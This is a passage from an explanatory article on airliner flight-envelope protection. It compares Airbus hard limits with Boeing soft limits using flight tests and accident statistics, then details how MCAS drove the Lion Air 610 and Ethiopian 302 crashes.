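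In direct mode the aircraft loses its stall, overspeed and bank-angle protections, and the trim switches move the stabilizer directly instead of selecting a speed. The aircraft remains flyable, and the Air Line Pilots Association's test programme for the 777 included a landing in this mode.

Failures can also remove the protections without the crew touching the switch. If the computers lose all air data, for example, they enter secondary mode, in which they still command the surfaces but provide no envelope protection. If all three computers fail, the aircraft enters direct mode automatically. The Lufthansa crew in 2014 had no such switch, but a 777 crew can use theirs to disconnect the computers in seconds if they realise the computers are the problem.

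### Why Boeing chose soft limits

Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes Boeing's philosophy as "The pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane". US regulation 91.3 has similar wording, but Boeing applied the principle to the controls as well. Bartley writes that none of the 777's protective features limits what the pilot can do, and that the extra control force is meant to warn the pilot that a command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope.

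Boeing also wanted the 777 to feel familiar. Its cockpit controls closely resemble those of the mechanically controlled 747-400, and the two pilots' columns are linked so that they move together. Bartley claims that pilots can move to the 777 from a conventional jet without specialised training. To check the handling before full-scale development, Boeing modified a 757 in 1992 so that the first officer's controls worked through the new control laws while the captain's stayed mechanical. Pilots from Boeing, its customers and the regulators flew it.

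Familiarity explains why Boeing kept the column and its changing forces, but it is a weak argument for soft limits in general. Lauber made a similar argument for Airbus, whose hard limits give a consistent feel from the small A319 to the much larger A340. Each company was staying consistent with its own aircraft. SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022) recommends low-speed and bank-angle protection in new designs, with either hard or soft limits.

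### The 737 does not have these protections

The 737 is older than Boeing's fly-by-wire designs and still has mostly mechanical controls. Like other conventional jets, it has a stick shaker and spoken warnings, but it has neither the 777's control law nor its limits on trim speed. In such aircraft, as SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* puts it, "nothing prevents the aircraft from stalling".

MCAS was not one of Boeing's soft limits. Near a stall, the 777's computers stop trimming the stabilizer and make the column harder to pull back, whereas MCAS moved the 737 MAX's stabilizer to push the nose down.

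### Soft limits on a sidestick

Soft limits need controls that let the pilot easily feel a change in force. A column moves a long way, and the pilot moves it with the whole arm. Suppose the force starts to rise in the last third of the backward travel. On a column that moves nine inches, the pilot has three inches in which to notice. On a sidestick whose top moves two inches, the pilot has about two-thirds of an inch, and a startled pilot could pull through that before noticing. This may be why the unpublished Boeing and Calspan research mentioned earlier found that rising forces work poorly on controls with little travel.

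A second problem with a passive sidestick is that its springs resist according only to how far the pilot moves it, while the edge of the envelope changes with speed. A demand for 1.5 g can stall the wing at low speed but is harmless at high speed. Springs cannot get stiffer at 1.5 g in one case and at 2.5 g in the other, but Boeing's column can because it has powered feel units.

An active sidestick has motors that change its resistance in flight. A computer can make the stick stiffen or shake at the position that corresponds to the current limit, and can move that position as the aircraft's speed changes. This solves the problem with springs. The stick's travel is still short, but a sudden increase in force might be easier to notice than a gradual one.

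*Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection* (Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues, 2024) connected a commercial active stick to a simulated F-16. The stick had 24 degrees of travel and could resist with up to 27 pounds of force. Its settings included how force varied with position, the damping and a shaker, and its motors could lock it in place.

Their protection first turns the load-factor limit into an equivalent angle of attack:

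$$\alpha_{\max}^{n_z} = \frac{W\,n_{z,\max}}{\bar{q}\,S\,C_{z_\alpha}}$$

where $W$ is the aircraft's weight, $n_{z,\max}$ the highest permitted load factor, $\bar{q}$ the dynamic pressure ($\tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2$), $S$ the wing area and $C_{z_\alpha}$ the rate at which the vertical force coefficient changes with angle of attack. The software compares this angle with the ordinary angle-of-attack limit and uses the smaller one. As the aircraft approaches it, the software fades out the pilot's command and adds an opposing pitch command. A similar function limits bank.

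In simulation without the protection, a pitch command that was itself within limits could still push the aircraft past its angle-of-attack or load-factor limit. Turning the protection on kept the aircraft within these limits. The researchers recorded the stick's force and displacement during the manoeuvre. They call the results preliminary and report no trial in which pilots compared different stick forces.

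The study shows that an active stick and envelope protection can run together in real time, but it did not test a soft limit. The software overruled the pilot's command near the boundary, so pulling harder would not have taken the aircraft past it. A soft limit built with the same equipment would have to let the command through and use the stick's motors only to make the stick harder to move. Pilots would then need to fly it under pressure to see whether they notice the resistance in time and can still overcome it when they need to.

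## What flight tests and accident records say about hard and soft limits

In 1999 the Air Line Pilots Association published the results of flying an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777 through the same emergency pull-up to avoid the ground. Its pilots got more consistent results with the A330's hard limits, but said they preferred the 777's soft ones. Accident statistics since then show that airliners with envelope protection lose control much less often than older types, but they do not show which kind of limit is better.

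### The 1999 flights

At the time, the leading cause of fatal airline accidents was flying a working aircraft into the ground by mistake. Warning systems gave crews between 5 and 60 seconds to react. An industry task force had recommended that pilots of all aircraft types escape by applying full thrust and raising the nose at 3 degrees per second. Airbus told its customers to pull the stick fully back instead, but no US airline followed this advice because none thought it prudent. The association wanted to find out whether the standard pull left some of the performance of fly-by-wire aircraft unused.

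Three of its pilots flew both aircraft: Ron Rogers, an A320 captain at United; Terry Lutz, an A320 first officer at Northwest who had taught at the US Air Force's test pilot school; and Joe Kohler, a 747 captain at Northwest. Steve Stowe, a Delta first officer and former Air Force test pilot, joined them on the 777. None of them held a licence rating for either type, but everyone who flew the A330 had one for the similar A320. They practised in engineering simulators, then flew the A330-200 for over two hours in Toulouse and the 777-300 for almost five in Seattle.

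Each escape manoeuvre began in a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. "Landing" in this table means that the flaps and landing gear were down:

| Aircraft | Speed | Rate at which the nose rose | Load factor | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, flaps and gear up | 250 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| A330, flaps and gear up | 250 knots | 5.5°/s (full back stick) | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
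| A330, landing | 146 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 82 ft | 7.8 s |
| A330, landing | 145 knots | 6.0°/s (full back stick) | 1.44 g | 52 ft | 5.3 s |
| 777, flaps and gear up | 300 knots | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, flaps and gear up | 300 knots | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |
| 777, landing | 150 knots | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| 777, landing | 150 knots | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s |

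The A330 lost less height with full back stick than with the slower pull in both configurations. For the landing configuration, the association's text gives losses of 35 and 75 feet but its table gives 52 and 82, so full back stick saved either 40 or 30 feet. The advantage grew as the aircraft climbed. By the time the slower pull had brought the A330 back to its starting height, full back stick would have put it 115 feet higher in the landing configuration and 172 feet higher with everything retracted. Evans wrote that about 100 feet separates survival from death in most crashes of this kind.

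On the 777, the rapid pull reduced the altitude loss by 20 feet with the flaps and gear up but increased it by 17 feet in the landing configuration, where the simulator had predicted an improvement. The association gives no reason, and with so few runs the difference could be chance. In that landing run, the pilot pulled to 30 degrees nose-up and set off the stick shaker. The 777 gained 900 feet and then stopped climbing, at 105 knots with full thrust. In other hard pulls, the nose overshot its target by two or three degrees. On the A330, the pilot only had to hold the stick against its stop.

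These numbers are not a valid basis for ranking the two aircraft. The 777 flew 50 knots faster with its flaps up and weighed 501,000 pounds, compared with 402,600 for the A330. The test cards also list Rogers as the pilot for the escape manoeuvres in both aircraft, so the measurements may reflect one person's technique.

The tests also say little about load limits, because no recorded run reached 2.5 g. A descent of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. An aircraft that could jump instantly to 1.83 g would stop that descent in

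$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g(n-1)} = \frac{25^2}{2 \times 32.2 \times 0.83} \approx 12 \text{ feet}$$

where $v$ is the rate of descent and $n$ the load factor. The A330 lost 40 feet, so most of the loss came before the load had built up. In a shallow descent like this, a quick pull matters much more than a high maximum g.

### Why the testers still preferred soft limits

The association found no distinct advantage for either aircraft in raw performance. Pilots reached a given target faster and more consistently in the Airbus, and they needed no special training to use full back stick. United Airlines changed its escape procedure as a result.

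The team nevertheless preferred soft limits. It called this "a subjective judgement", based on the possibility that a pilot might one day need the aircraft's full performance in a situation the designers had not foreseen. The flights tested an emergency that designers had foreseen, so their measurements neither contradict this preference nor support it. The preference came from a union that already held that design must not limit a captain's authority. On the other hand, the pilots' experience on the A320 may have helped the Airbus results.

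The association's own example of an accident that fly-by-wire might have prevented supports hard limits. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, during an escape manoeuvre. According to the accident report, if the crew had held the aircraft exactly at the angle where the stick shaker activates, it could have been 300 feet above the point where it first struck, and still climbing. Holding that angle by hand is difficult because the speed and column forces keep changing, but a hard angle-of-attack limit holds it for the pilot.

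The association wanted to combine the two designs. Besides the override it proposed for Airbus aircraft, it suggested that the 777's computers treat an abrupt pull as a request for maximum performance and raise the nose as fast as the angle-of-attack and load limits allowed. A startled pilot would get the best performance within those limits from a simple movement, and could exceed them only by pulling harder.

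Something similar already existed for engine thrust. Engine computers often hold back some of the thrust an engine can produce, sometimes to save fuel and reduce wear. On the MD-90, a pilot could push the throttles through a bar to get over 30,000 pounds per engine instead of the usual 25,000 or 28,000, and the computer still kept the engine from overspeeding.

United's simulators gave some idea of how much the extra thrust helps. In one wind-shear encounter after take-off, an A320 lost an average of 495 feet with one engine model and 395 feet with another that had roughly 10% more thrust. A 777 lost 380 feet with 74,000 pounds of thrust per engine and 200 feet with 90,000. The autopilot flew the 777 runs, which removed differences in pilot technique. But more thrust can make an aircraft harder to control, particularly if one engine fails, so saving money is not the only reason to limit it.

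### What more than 2.5 g would buy

A higher load limit matters most in a steep dive. An aircraft pulling out at speed $V$ follows a curve whose radius is roughly

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g(n-1)}$$

At 150 metres per second (about 290 knots), the pull-up radius $R$ is 1,530 metres at 2.5 g and 830 metres at 3.75 g, the load that the structure must survive. Recovering from a dive at angle $\gamma$ loses about $R(1-\cos\gamma)$ of height. From a 30-degree dive, that is 205 metres at 2.5 g and 112 metres at 3.75 g. From a three-degree descent, which is 1,500 feet per minute at this speed, it is about two metres and one metre. The formula assumes constant speed and leaves out the time the load takes to build up.

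In the association's simulator example, a Boeing 727 recovered from a severe upset at 3.5 to 4 g. It lost over 5,000 feet and levelled out less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With a limit of 2.5 g, it would have lost considerably more height and might have hit the ground.

The 4.9 g calculated earlier for a lightly loaded A320 comes from $n = W_{\text{eq}}/W$, the total load on the structure divided by the aircraft's weight. A pilot who pulled 4.9 g would use up the 50% safety margin. Keeping the margin would limit the pilot to about 3.3 g, which at 150 metres per second would still cut the radius from 1,530 metres to about 1,000.

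Airbus answered that no engineering analysis supported 4.9 g, and the same answer applies to 3.3 g. The formula treats the aircraft as a single weight, but the engines weigh the same after the fuel has gone. At 3.3 g, the engine mounts carry about a third more than at 2.5 g. The weight of fuel in the wings also offsets some of the upward bending from lift, and this effect disappears as the aircraft burns the fuel. The rules require proof of strength only to 3.75 g, about 15% above 3.3 g. A limit that varied with weight might well be safe, but Airbus would first have to check the structure part by part.

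### China Airlines 006 and the override button

Rogers and Airbus's John Lauber disagreed about the override button partly because they drew different lessons from a 1985 accident. On 19 February, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985*). At 41,000 feet, its right outboard engine lost thrust. The autopilot used more and more aileron to keep the aircraft from rolling, while the captain concentrated on the engine and did not correct with the rudder.

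When the autopilot reached the limit of its authority and the crew had to take over, the aircraft rolled and dived. Evans writes that it fell to 9,000 feet in about two minutes and passed through 5 g as the crew recovered. The forces tore off the left elevator, most of the right one and a large part of the horizontal stabilizer. The crew landed in San Francisco and everyone survived.

Supporters of an override cite this as a case where a crew saved an aircraft by pulling far more than 2.5 g. Lauber replied that an Airbus A340 would never have entered the dive. As it slowed, the low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. He said the Airbus design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations that require more than 2.5 g.

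Lauber may well be right about how the A340 would have behaved, but that supports low-speed protection, which an aircraft can have together with an override button. He conceded that Airbus's designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance. Rogers pointed out that Airbus's software includes a special control law for abnormal attitudes, which shows that Airbus expected its aircraft to sometimes leave the normal envelope. Severe turbulence in another aircraft's wake, for example, could cause this.

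The China Airlines crew may not have needed 5 g. They recovered with 9,000 feet (about 2,700 metres) to spare. By the formula above, pulling out of a vertical dive at 150 metres per second takes about 960 metres more at 2.5 g than at 5 g, so the gentler pull would have been enough. At 250 metres per second the difference is about 2,650 metres, nearly all the height they had left. Evans gives neither the speed nor the dive angle at the start of the pull. Judging by the damage, the crew may also have come close to losing the aircraft by pulling so hard.

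Lauber made the stronger objection that nobody had data for training pilots to use the button. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a career, and ordinary training simulators cannot reproduce sustained high g. Most pilots would therefore use the button for the first time in a real emergency. Lauber also compared hard limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot can, although the pilot does not fully control them. Rogers answered that pilots can switch the anti-skid system off.

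The association objected even more strongly to a system that would start a manoeuvre by itself. Airbus was considering giving its planned A3XX, which became the A380, an automatic pull-up after a ground warning. The association called this "unconscionable" without a pilot override, because ground warnings are sometimes false. An aircraft in a holding pattern can get a false warning when its radar altimeter picks up another aircraft below. If it then climbed automatically, it could hit a third aircraft above.

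### What Airbus's 89% figure compares

Airbus credits envelope protection with an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives newer figures of 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight and 89% fewer that were hull losses, meaning the aircraft was destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair.

These figures compare what Airbus calls the fourth generation of jets with the third. The fourth generation consists of fly-by-wire aircraft, starting with the A320 in 1988. It includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, and the Embraer jets that still handle in the classical way. The third generation dates from 1980 and covers the 757, the 767 and every 737 since the 1980s, including the MAX. Airbus aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, so the fourth-generation figures mostly reflect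 aircraft with hard limits. But third-generation aircraft mostly lack full envelope protection, so the comparison cannot show whether soft limits would have done worse than hard ones.

The 91% figure also averages over each generation's whole history. The third generation's average includes years before the A320 entered service, and airlines have improved their training and safety management since then. Comparing the two generations over the same years removes part of this problem. From 2016 to 2025, Airbus counted no fatal loss-of-control accidents in fourth-generation jets, against about 0.06 per million flights in the third generation. At that rate, the 21 million fourth-generation flights in 2025 alone would have produced about one such accident, so a decade without any is unlikely to be luck.

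Some of the difference probably has other causes. Newer jets may fly for different airlines, on different routes and from better-equipped airports. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, are also 60% rarer in the fourth generation, and limits on stalling or banking have little to do with most of those. If the same causes also reduced loss-of-control accidents by 60%, there would be 40 in the fourth generation for every 100 in the third, even without envelope protection. The actual number is 9, so protection would account for the drop from 40 to 9, or a little over three quarters. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that the benefit is large even if Airbus overstates it.

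The 91% may also leave out some of the harm that protections themselves can do, because Airbus puts an accident in another category if a system failure was its main cause. If a faulty protection pushed an aircraft into the ground, the crash might not count as loss of control. The count covers only commercial flights, so it leaves out the A330 that Airbus lost with its crew on a test flight in Toulouse in 1994.

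A more direct comparison is between the hard-limited A330 and the soft-limited 777, both long-haul jets with two engines. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists six hull losses for the A330 and four for the 777, which works out to 0.36 per million departures for each. The match means little with so few accidents, since one more would raise the 777's rate to 0.45 and one fewer would lower it to 0.27. Boeing also counts hull losses from all causes, including many that no flight-envelope limit could have prevented.

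### Regulators and researchers accept either kind

*Implementation Plan for Flight Envelope Protection in New Airplane Designs* (2003), the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) plan behind the SE040 recommendation, called envelope protection the most effective way to prevent future loss-of-control accidents. CAST, a US group of government and industry bodies, asked manufacturers for low-speed and bank-angle protections and automatic compensation for uneven engine thrust, but it did not choose between hard and soft limits.

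The plan did not include a load-factor limit, which Rogers and Lauber were arguing about. According to the plan, the benefits would come slowly because new designs take many years to become a large part of the fleet. CAST later made a separate request for bank-angle protection in new fly-by-wire aircraft, and closed the request because manufacturers had already met its intent.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also concludes that neither philosophy is inherently better. The report studies Airbus and Boeing for lessons about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Its evidence is a small number of accidents, which show how each approach can fail but not how often.

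Kahn and colleagues' main Airbus case is Air France 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes for about a minute. The autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to alternate law, which removed the hard stall protection. The crew did not adapt to the change. They pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and did not recover, although a stall warning sounded. Kahn and colleagues blame both the crew's errors and a flood of alerts that made the stall hard to recognise. They also report concern that pilots who depend on protection lose the skills they need when it disappears. The accident is consistent with that concern but cannot prove it, since crews have stalled conventional jets too.

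Kahn and colleagues reprint an FAA summary of each company's design principles. One Airbus principle is that, inside the normal envelope, automation must not work against the pilot "except when absolutely necessary for safety". The Qantas A330's automation violated this principle in 2008, when false data caused it to pitch the aircraft down in level flight. One Boeing principle is to design for what pilots already know from training and experience. Kahn and colleagues argue that Boeing may have violated this principle with MCAS, because it did not properly tell 737 MAX pilots about the new software.

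## What MCAS did in the two 737 MAX accidents

MCAS was software in the 737 MAX's flight computers that trimmed the nose down at a high angle of attack. On three flights in 2018 and 2019, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated it repeatedly when the aircraft was not close to stalling. One crew cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely. The other two flights, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302, crashed within minutes of take-off.

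### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. A pilot pulling towards a stall would therefore have needed less extra force to keep raising the nose. US certification rules require the force needed to pull the column to increase as the aircraft slows towards a stall, so that pilots do not stall it by accident.

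MCAS made the column heavier by moving the stabilizer nose-down. The pilot then had to pull the column further back to hold the same angle of attack, and the column resists more the further it moves. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, gives the aims as "a desirable increase in stick force gradient and a reduced pitch up tendency". Creedy (2019) writes in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high.

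Journalists often called MCAS an anti-stall system, as the Indonesian magazine Tempo did in *Lion Air Not Airworthy on Flight before Crash*. Boeing rejected the label and was probably right technically. A stick pusher or an Airbus hard limit keeps acting until the angle of attack comes down. MCAS moved the stabilizer by a set amount and then stopped, even if the aircraft was still close to a stall, and a pilot who pulled harder could still stall it. But the label was fairly close, because MCAS made the column heavier to pull, which makes an accidental stall less likely, and it lowered the nose, which is also how pilots recover from a stall.

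### The original logic

The 737 already had a function that moved the stabilizer by itself in manual flight. This speed trim function trims nose-down when the aircraft slows and nose-up when it speeds up. Boeing made MCAS part of the same system. On the MAX as first delivered, it worked like this:

1. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.
2. One of the two flight computers was in charge on each flight, and it read the angle of attack only from the vane on its own side. MCAS started when that reading passed a threshold, which depended on the Mach number.
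3. The trim motor moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees. The exact amount depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number.
4. If the angle of attack then fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
5. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

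The left computer was active after power-up, and the two computers then alternated between flights. A faulty left vane could therefore trigger MCAS only on flights when the left computer was active.

KNKT traces the reset in step 5 to an assumption that pilots would keep trimming until the aircraft was back in balance, so each new command would start from a safe position. But the FAA (2020) found that pressing the trim switch for any length of time reset MCAS, even if the pilot had not finished correcting the trim, and that each new command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position.

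The motor moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, according to the Ethiopian investigators' final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). A full command of 2.5 degrees therefore took about 9.3 seconds. The cockpit trim scale has one unit per degree and runs from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17. The Ethiopian aircraft took off at 5.6 units, so two full commands would use 5 of its 5.6 degrees of nose-down travel.

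Suppose the pilot trims back $r$ degrees after each full command. After $n$ cycles the stabilizer is at

$$s_n = s_0 - n\,(2.5 - r)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting position. If the pilot trims back the full 2.5 degrees every time, the stabilizer stays where it was. If the pilot trims back only 1 degree, it ends up 1.5 degrees further nose-down after every cycle. From 5.6 units it goes to 4.1, then 2.6, then 1.1.

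This example is illustrative, because actual commands were often smaller or cut short, but it shows how quickly the stabilizer could run out of travel. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain needed nine seconds to undo what MCAS had done in seven, which suggests that the pilots' switches moved the stabilizer at only about 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up. Trimming back 1 degree would take five seconds, so with the five-second wait a cycle would last about 19 seconds. The third command would end 48 seconds after the first began, with the stabilizer at 0.1 units.

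### Why pulling the column did not stop it

On every 737, moving the column opens a switch that blocks electric trim in the opposite direction. If the stabilizer starts running nose-down by mistake, the pilot will naturally pull back, which stops the stabilizer.

MCAS made the column heavier by trimming nose-down while the pilot pulled back. The column switch would have blocked that trim. Boeing therefore changed the switching unit on the first officer's side so that, while MCAS was active, pulling back still moved the elevator but no longer stopped the stabilizer trim.

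The trim switches stopped MCAS, but only until five seconds after the pilot released them. Extending the flaps stopped it for as long as they stayed extended. Engaging the autopilot would also have stopped it, but with false sensor data the autopilot either failed to engage or soon disconnected.

The lasting remedy was a pair of cutout switches just behind the thrust levers. Moving either one to CUTOUT removed power from the trim motor, so neither the computers nor the pilots' trim switches could move the stabilizer. The crew then had to move it by hand, using a large wheel beside the thrust levers.

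### The Lion Air flight before the accident

The Lion Air aircraft had been showing speed and altitude faults since 26 October 2018. On 28 October, engineers in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and nobody noticed. That night the aircraft left for Jakarta with 182 passengers. An off-duty first officer qualified on the MAX was sitting in the cockpit's spare seat.

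The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and ran for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. A warning also appeared because the left and right airspeeds disagreed. The captain compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument, concluded that his own display was wrong and gave control to the first officer. Soon afterwards, as the captain looked down to get the checklist handbook, the off-duty pilot told him the aircraft was diving.

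The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to trim. Each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer began moving nose-down again within seconds. After three rounds, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided it was a runaway stabilizer, a fault that 737 crews had a checklist for, and moved the cutout switches. A few minutes later he turned the electric trim back on to see what would happen. The nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he cut it out again, and the crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

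Press reports credited the off-duty pilot with this. The Jakarta Post's *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (2019) cites unnamed sources who said he told the crew to cut the power, but the head of KNKT would not discuss his role. KNKT's final report says that he warned about the dive and that the captain recognised the runaway stabilizer. Either way, a third qualified person was watching the aircraft while the captain looked for a checklist. The crew also knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, which KNKT thought "may have helped", according to FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware*.

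The captain continued to Jakarta because none of the three checklists he had used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. FlightGlobal reports that KNKT called this decision "highly unusual". Boeing's records list 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated. Crews returned to the departure airport on 21 of them, diverted on three, and continued to their destination on only five, including this one.

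After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed and that a warning light for the elevator feel system had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of the other faults, or the cutout switches, which someone had moved back to normal after landing. An alert that the two vanes disagreed could have pointed to the sensor, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

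The captain came closer to describing MCAS in a separate electronic report to the airline. He wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction" and guessed that the difference in airspeeds caused this. The airline's safety department acknowledged his report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta at 6:20 on 29 October with 189 people on board. The captain had flu, and the airline had called the first officer at four in the morning for a flight that was not on his schedule. Neither pilot's manual mentioned MCAS. As on the night before, the stick shaker started at take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

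About two minutes into the flight the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain called for some flap and trimmed back up. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, but the crew apparently did not know that extending them had stopped it. They kept the flaps out for more than two minutes, then retracted them again without any discussion on the voice recording. MCAS started again as soon as the flaps were up.

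For the next five minutes, the captain countered every MCAS command with his trim switch. The times in KNKT's account add up to about 96 seconds of nose-down trim by MCAS, over 21 activations, and about 122 seconds of nose-up trim by the crew. The pilots' switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, so the two roughly cancelled out. The stabilizer went from 6.2 units to 4.8 over this period.

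Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the captain had asked for. He took more than a minute to find it, then read it aloud between calls from air traffic control, which kept giving the crew new headings although they had reported a flight control problem. The checklist did not cover the stabilizer, and neither pilot mentioned the runaway stabilizer checklist. The captain asked a flight attendant to bring an engineer, who was travelling as a passenger, to the cockpit.

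At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to fly. The published transcript contains no explanation of the trimming he had been doing. The first officer trimmed too, but in much shorter bursts:

| Time | What moved the stabilizer | Position afterwards | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | MCAS, 8 s down | 3.4 units | |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, 1 s up | 3.5 | |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, 3 s down, then first officer, 1 s up | 2.9 | 65 lb |
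| 6:31:19 | First officer, 4 s up | 3.4 | |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, 8 s down | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, 2 s up | 1.3 | |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, 4 s down | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 6:31:46 | First officer, 2 s up | not given | |
| 6:31:53 | MCAS, until the recording ended | | |

The captain had trimmed for about six seconds per MCAS command, and the first officer trimmed for about two. The first officer said twice that the aircraft was going down. The captain was talking to air traffic control about altitudes and answered that it was okay. Ten seconds later, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at about 6:32, killing everyone on board.

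The last minute resembles the illustrative example. A pilot who trims too little loses a little more of the stabilizer's travel each time. The first officer may have thought he was correcting an ordinary trim problem, since a second or two on the switch is often enough in normal flying.

### What KNKT found about maintenance and the crew

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, listed nine contributing factors in its report and judged MCAS's design and certification inadequate. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, interprets the report as treating Boeing as the catalyst and the other factors as also necessary for the accident.

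The reading was false because a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor before Lion Air received it. KNKT could not establish that the engineers in Denpasar had performed the installation test properly, but it confirmed that the test in Boeing's manual would have caught the error. Because entries were missing from the log, neither the engineers in Jakarta nor the next crew had the most useful facts about the flight from Denpasar. BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, reproduces the finding about the log as the eighth factor.

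The ninth factor KNKT identified was that the crew of flight 610 did not manage the alerts, the repeated trimming and the radio calls effectively. KNKT attributed this to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in hand-flying, checklist use and communication that instructors had already seen in training. For example, the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight, according to his records from 2016, and in 2017 an instructor wrote that he misunderstood the basic principle of stall recovery.

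The crew of the earlier flight showed that pilots could survive the failure with the information available, but they are a weak standard for judging the crew of flight 610. The earlier crew had an extra pilot and knew about the new sensor, and still went through three cycles before using the cutout switches.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. The captain, 29, had flown about 8,100 hours, and the first officer, 25, had flown 361. Both angle-of-attack vanes gave normal readings during the take-off roll. Just after lift-off the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in under a second, while the right stayed at about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed display began to read too low.

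The autopilot engaged on the crew's third attempt and stayed on for 32 seconds. It trimmed one degree nose-down, to 4.6 units, to reach a minimum speed that was also false because it was calculated from the false angle of attack. It disconnected as the flaps were finishing their retraction. Four seconds later the flaps were up, and all the conditions for MCAS to activate were met.

The first command lasted nine seconds and moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units, the full 2.5 degrees. The captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed up for two seconds, which brought the stabilizer only to 2.3 units. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. This time the captain held the switch for nine seconds, but the stabilizer only returned to 2.3 units. Only 35 seconds after the first command began, the first officer suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed.

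The switches worked, and the stabilizer did not move when the computer issued a third command a few seconds later. But cutting the power had fixed the stabilizer at 2.3 units, half the 4.6 units at which MCAS had first acted. The pilots could have returned it to 4.6 with about 12 more seconds on their electric trim switches before the power was cut. Because they had not, they had to hold the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds for the next two and a half minutes. Both pilots often pulled together, and the nose dropped when only one did.

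The speed made this worse. The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, which set off a warning that lasted until the end. About 70 seconds after the cutout, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and said it was not working.

The wheel is connected mechanically to the jackscrew that moves the stabilizer, so a pilot turning it works against the air loads on the tail. These loads rise with the square of speed, so they are about twice as large at 360 knots as at 250. The raised elevator adds to the load on the jackscrew. Easing the column forward for a moment can reduce that load enough for the wheel to turn, but the aircraft then loses height, and this one was already low, with its nose tending to drop.

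After more than two minutes of pulling, the captain said the pitch was not enough and then "Put them up". The voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. The flight recorder does not store the position of these switches, but it records the pilots' trim inputs only when both are in the normal position. After the click, it recorded two short nose-up inputs, so EAIB concluded that the crew had turned electric trim back on.

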